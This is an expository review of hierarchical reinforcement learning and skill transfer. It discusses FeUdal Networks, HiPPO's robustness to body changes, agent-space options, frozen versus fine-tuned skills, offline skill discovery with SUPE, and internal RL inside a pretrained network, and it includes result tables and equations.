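The original task's reward also shapes the space. In FuN, the layer that computes the latent state learns through the manager, which learns from the game's score. Suppose a warehouse robot with this design earns a reward for every box it delivers, whatever the colour. Its latent state can leave out colour without reducing that reward. If it does, and the next task rewards only red boxes, the manager can't set a subgoal that directs the worker to a red box rather than a blue one.

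The designer could retrain the layer to represent colour, but the old subgoal vectors would then change meaning and the worker would have to relearn them. If the designer freezes the layer instead, the worker keeps its abilities, but the subgoals still can't represent colour.

### The action-repeat test

Only FuN's worker selects primitive actions, so the subgoal space doesn't have to change when the agent's body does. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* therefore suggests that a manager could transfer to a robot with a different physical design, or to one that acts at a different frequency.

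Vezhnevets and colleagues tested a version of this on Atari games. They first trained FuN in the usual way, with each chosen action repeated for four frames. They then copied the parameters of both levels into a new agent that chose an action on every frame, and adjusted by hand the settings that depend on time:

| Setting | Original agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's horizon | 10 steps (40 frames) | 40 steps (40 frames) |
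| Groups in the manager's dilated LSTM | 10 | 40 |
| A discount factor of 0.99, for example | 0.99 per step | about 0.9975 per step |

The groups share weights, so the extra groups needed no new parameters. The researchers then trained the new agent without action repeat. They compared it with a flat LSTM agent transferred in a similar way, and with FuN and LSTM agents trained without action repeat from the start.

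The transferred FuN agent did significantly better than all the other agents. Its earlier training helped on every game tested, but the LSTM agent's helped only on Ms. Pac-Man.

The transferred agents had already trained on the same game, so the lead over agents that started from scratch doesn't measure a saving in total experience. The transferred LSTM agent is a fairer baseline, but without action repeat its memory updates four times as often per second of play, and the researchers could adjust only its discount factor. FuN's memory has a setting for how often each part of it updates, so they could restore the original timing. Some of FuN's advantage may come from that setting rather than from the split between manager and worker.

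Changing the action repeat is also a mild change to the body. The game, screen, score and joystick moves stay the same, and "left" still goes left, but for a quarter as long. The copied worker can therefore choose sensible actions from the first frame. Switching from a four-legged robot to a six-legged one would require training a new worker, because the old worker's output layer wouldn't fit the extra joints.

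The researchers copied both levels, so the test can't show how much the manager contributed. A more direct test would pair a trained manager with an untrained worker on a new body, and compare them with an untrained manager and worker on the same body.

### Heavier robots and slippery floors

Li, Florensa and colleagues (2019), in *Sub-Policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, changed the body in another way, without retraining. Their agent, HiPPO, has a higher level that picks one of several skills. Both levels learn from the task reward using PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Each skill runs for 10 steps in one version and for a random number of steps in another.

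They trained the agents to collect apples and avoid bombs, then changed the robot's mass, joint damping, inertia or friction, one at a time. The table shows the average returns for the ant:

| Agent | Original | Mass | Damping | Inertia | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat PPO | 2.25 | 2.53 | 2.13 | 2.36 | 1.96 |
| HiPPO, 10 steps per skill | 3.84 | 3.31 | 3.37 | 2.88 | 3.07 |
| HiPPO, random duration | 3.22 | 3.37 | 2.57 | 3.36 | 2.84 |

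Both hierarchical agents scored higher than the flat one under every change. But they had started higher, and the version with 10-step skills lost between 12% and 25% of its return, while the flat agent never lost more than 13% and sometimes improved. With a snake robot, the flat agent's return fell only when the inertia changed, while both versions of HiPPO lost at least 20% under every change. The results show that a better agent can stay better on an altered body, but give little reason to think that hierarchy makes an agent less sensitive to such changes.

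Random durations seemed to help, leading to a smaller loss than 10-step skills in six of the eight comparisons, perhaps because each skill had to start and stop in more varied situations during training. The snake results need some caution because the damping and friction scores are identical for all three agents, which may be a copying error.

### Skills in the agent's own terms

A skill can fail in a new place even if the agent's body hasn't changed. Suppose a robot learns to go through a door at position (10, 4) on its floor plan. In the next building, the door is at (3, 7). The robot's motors and the door handle work as before, but the policy takes coordinates as input and was never trained with a door at (3, 7).

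Konidaris and Barto, in *Building Portable Options* (2007), proposed that agents learn such options in *agent-space*, a set of features that are available in every task and keep the same meaning, such as the distance and direction to the nearest door. *Problem-space* is the full description of a particular task, including details such as the robot's position on the floor plan. When the robot is at (8, 4) in the first building or (1, 7) in the second, it is two metres from a door. These positions are different states in problem-space, but both are "door two metres ahead" in agent-space. An option whose policy, starting condition and stopping condition all use agent-space therefore works in both buildings.

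An option in agent-space can't respond differently to two doors that look the same to the robot's sensors, even if one leads to the kitchen and the other to the stairs. The higher level can keep the floor plan and decide when to use the option, which resembles information hiding in the 1992 system. But the higher level still has to learn each new floor plan, so reusable skills save only part of the learning. Someone also has to know in advance which features will keep their meaning in new tasks.

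Another drawback of options for reaching particular places is that many subgoals may call for the same underlying skill, as Niekum and Barto point out in *Clustering via Dirichlet Process Mixture Models for Portable Skill Discovery*. An agent that treats each of 20 doorways as a separate subgoal ends up with 20 options, although one would do. Such options waste experience and often transfer only to tasks with an identical state space. Niekum and Barto's remedy, as the paper's title indicates, is to group the subgoals.

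Shared features can also transfer knowledge about what is promising, instead of behaviour. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features* (Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto, 2012) describes an agent that learns a *shaping function* over a sequence of tasks, which guides it before it has found the real reward. The learned function significantly improved performance on a later related task. For instance, a robot that has often found its charger near a humming sound could start by valuing places where the hum is louder. This depends on the hum still coming from near the charger, just as a reused door-opening skill depends on doors still opening the same way.

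### When frozen skills hold an agent back

Many researchers freeze the skills when the task changes and train only a new higher level. Li, Florensa and colleagues tested whether freezing the skills limits the agent. In one set of tasks, a hopping or running robot earned a reward of 1 for each wall of random height it cleared. The researchers started from six skills learned with DIAYN in an environment without walls.

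In the other set, the snake and the ant again collected apples, but with a penalty for moving fast. The six starting skills came from training that had rewarded the robots for travelling as far as possible. Suppose each skill moves the ant at full speed in a different direction. A new higher level can then change the ant's direction but cannot slow it down.

Agents that kept training their skills learned at the same rate at first as agents with frozen skills, but they reached a higher final performance. They also did better than agents that learned everything from scratch. Freezing HIRO's lower level similarly hurt performance on Push and Fall.

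Further training has its own drawback if the agent must still do the old task, since a skill that has become slow and careful may no longer cover distance well. Li, Florensa and colleagues measured performance only on the new tasks. A designer could keep a copy of the original skills, but would then have to store another set for every task.

### General and specific skills

A designer who plans to freeze the skills has to decide how much control each one should give the higher level. With a skill such as "move the body two metres forward", the higher level chooses only the distance, so it explores quickly but can't place a foot on a particular step. A skill with targets for the body and both feet allows that, but the higher level has many more combinations to try.

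Gehring, Synnaeve and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021), measured this trade-off with a simulated two-legged robot. They described its configuration with five features: forward position, height, the tilt of its torso, and the position of each foot. Each non-empty combination of features defines a skill, which gives $2^5 - 1 = 31$ skills. One network learned all 31 in an environment that contained only the robot. For each of seven tasks, they then trained a separate higher-level policy with each skill.

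No single skill was best for every task. Controlling the body's position, height and tilt worked well on most tasks but badly when the robot had to cross gaps or shoot a ball at a goal. Shooting required control of its feet. The most general skill, which uses all five features, allowed some progress on every task, but more specific skills usually did better.

Gehring and colleagues then added a level that chooses which features to control, and can change its choice during an episode. On the stairs, this agent mostly controlled the torso on the way up and used the right foot to keep its balance on the way down. The table shows the average returns:

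| Agent | Hurdles and low bars | Stairs | Shooting at a goal | Balancing a pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat agent | 0.0 | 5.0 | −0.2 | 867 |
| HIRO, trained from scratch | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24 |
| Most general skill | 10.8 | 15.2 | 0.4 | 790 |
| Best single skill for each task | 12.7 | 16.2 | 0.5 | 868 |
| Chooses the features itself | 11.8 | 17.2 | 0.9 | 876 |

To find the best single skill for each task, the researchers had to train with each of the 31 separately. The agent that chose for itself did about as well without that search. It did clearly better at shooting, where about half the runs with a single skill scored nothing.

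Skills made little difference in the pole task, which gives a reward at every step. The flat agent was close to the best, and the general skill did slightly worse, although the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. This fits the earlier evidence that skills mainly help with exploration.

The comparison with the flat agent and HIRO leaves out pre-training, which took about three days on two GPUs. Learning each task took a further two days on one GPU. The pre-training time matters less if a robot has many tasks, because pre-training is needed only once per robot. With a more complex body, a 21-joint humanoid, no hierarchical agent made significant progress on the gaps or the shooting task.

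These skills avoid the coupling problem because people chose the subgoal space. The position of the left foot relative to the body means the same thing on stairs and on a football pitch, and the lower level receives only the robot's own state, so a ball or a hurdle adds nothing unfamiliar to its input. But the five features don't describe objects, so turning a key would require a new feature, or a higher level that could produce the right movements using only foot and torso positions.

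### Skills from recorded data

In *offline skill discovery*, as Klissarov and colleagues describe it, an agent extracts longer behaviours from an existing dataset, and a higher level later chooses among them. Recorded data can supply a wider range of behaviour than a designer would think to list.

Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration*, start from recordings with no rewards, such as an ant wandering around a maze. Their method, SUPE, cuts the recordings into segments $\tau$ of $H$ steps. An encoder $f$ summarises each segment as a skill vector $z$, and a lower-level policy $\pi$ learns to reproduce the segment's actions from the vector and the current state. Together they minimise

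$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z \mid s_0)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim f}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h, z)\right]$$

The first part keeps the skill vectors close to what another network $p$ predicts from the segment's starting state $s_0$, which limits how much detail about a single recording a vector can hold. The second part falls as the policy gets better at predicting the recorded actions. The skills stay fixed after this stage.

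When the agent faces a task, a higher level picks a new skill vector every $H$ steps. SUPE also reuses the recordings to train this higher level. If a segment shows the ant walking round a corner, the encoder can supply the skill vector that would have produced it, and the segment becomes an example of where that skill leads. The segment's reward is unknown, so the agent estimates it optimistically by adding the bonus from random network distillation to a predicted reward, and updates the estimate as it explores.

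SUPE consistently did better than earlier methods across 42 tasks with rare rewards, including mazes, football with an ant robot and manipulation with a robot arm. According to Wilcoxson and colleagues, earlier methods that learned skills from recordings discarded the recordings afterwards, and it was crucial to use them both during and after skill learning.

This is transfer to a new reward in the same environment, because Wilcoxson and colleagues assume that the recordings come from the environment in which the agent will later act. The recordings contain no rewards, so no single task's reward shapes the skill space, and it covers the new task to the extent that the recordings do. If the ant never turned left in the recordings, the skill space would lack left turns, and the higher level couldn't supply them.

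Another way to keep the reward out is to learn predictions that work for any reward. Klissarov and colleagues mention *successor features* as an example. For a given behaviour, the agent learns a list $\psi$ of how much of each feature it expects to collect, and multiplies it by a list $w$ of what each feature is worth:

$$q(s,a) = \psi(s,a) \cdot w$$

Suppose the warehouse robot predicts that it will deliver 3 red boxes and 1 blue one. If the reward is 1 for each box, the value is 4. If only red boxes are rewarded, the value is 3, and the robot doesn't have to relearn its predictions. This works only if the features already distinguish red from blue. Klissarov and colleagues don't cover these methods in detail because they don't necessarily produce skills that last many steps.

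### Reinforcement learning inside a pretrained network

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues went further with recorded data in their December 2025 paper. Without goal labels, they used a second network, the *metacontroller*, to find ways to change the goal of their action-predicting base network.

The metacontroller works on a frozen copy of the base network. At each step it proposes a code $\tilde z_t$ of eight numbers, and a *switch* $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 decides whether the new code replaces the old one:

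$$z_t = \beta_t\, \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

Another layer turns the code into a matrix that changes the base network's activations. The metacontroller is trained to improve the base network's predictions of the recorded actions, with access to the rest of the recording during training. A penalty keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian so that a random code will later produce meaningful behaviour. The switch learned to stay near 0 and jump to 1 almost exactly when the recorded agent changed its subgoal, although the objective doesn't specify when it should switch.

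For a new task, a policy that can't look ahead replaces the part that proposes codes. It learns by reinforcement learning while everything else stays fixed, a method Kobayashi and colleagues call *internal RL*. The policy chooses only when the switch acts, so it makes a few choices per episode instead of one at every step.

In the grid-world test, the agent faced a new sequence of subgoals. Each subgoal was to visit a pair of coloured places in order, and there were four such pairs. The training recordings covered 16 tasks with three subgoals each. The test task had six subgoals, and none of its five transitions between subgoals occurred in the training tasks. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and nothing otherwise, and visiting a wrong colour ended the episode.

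The base network alone completed such tasks roughly once in a million attempts. Kobayashi and colleagues tried to improve it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method commonly used to train language models, but successes were too rare for the network to learn from. Internal RL reached a high success rate in both the grid world and a version with an ant robot. None of the alternatives learned either task within a million episodes. These included CompILE, an older method that also finds skills in unlabelled recordings.

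The number of possible subgoal sequences shows why choosing among subgoals helps so much. An agent that carried out all four subgoals perfectly and chose among them at random would get six in a row right, on average, once in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ attempts.

But better exploration alone wasn't enough. When the researchers forced the metacontroller to choose a new code at every step, the agent also started with a fairly high success rate but failed to improve, which they attribute to harder credit assignment. Freezing the base network also mattered. When they trained it together with the metacontroller, the switch usually acted only once, at the start, much like an option that runs for the whole task.

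Freezing the network also deals with part of the coupling problem, because the codes keep their meaning while the new policy learns, and no task reward shaped them. To test how well a single code carries over, Kobayashi and colleagues took codes that had been active when the ant reached a certain colour and switched them on in other layouts, 30 steps into an episode. The ant then reached that colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. In a harder test, they used a code to send the ant from one colour straight to another that never followed it in the recordings, which raised the success rate from 10% to 24%. The codes do have an effect outside the situations they came from, but most attempts failed. Some of the failures may be due to the random sampling used to collect the codes.

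Coverage, the other part of the problem, remains unsolved. Every subgoal in the test tasks appeared many times in the recordings, and the test layouts came from the same random generator as the training layouts. The recordings were also of high quality. For the ant, they came from a trained expert that received the direction of the shortest path at every cell. Internal RL therefore transfers to new and longer sequences of known subgoals, but it relies on broad training data to cover those subgoals. The agent couldn't represent a ninth colour in the grid world, because the base network's input format has no place for it. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution because their tests were so controlled, and they leave larger models and tasks to future work.
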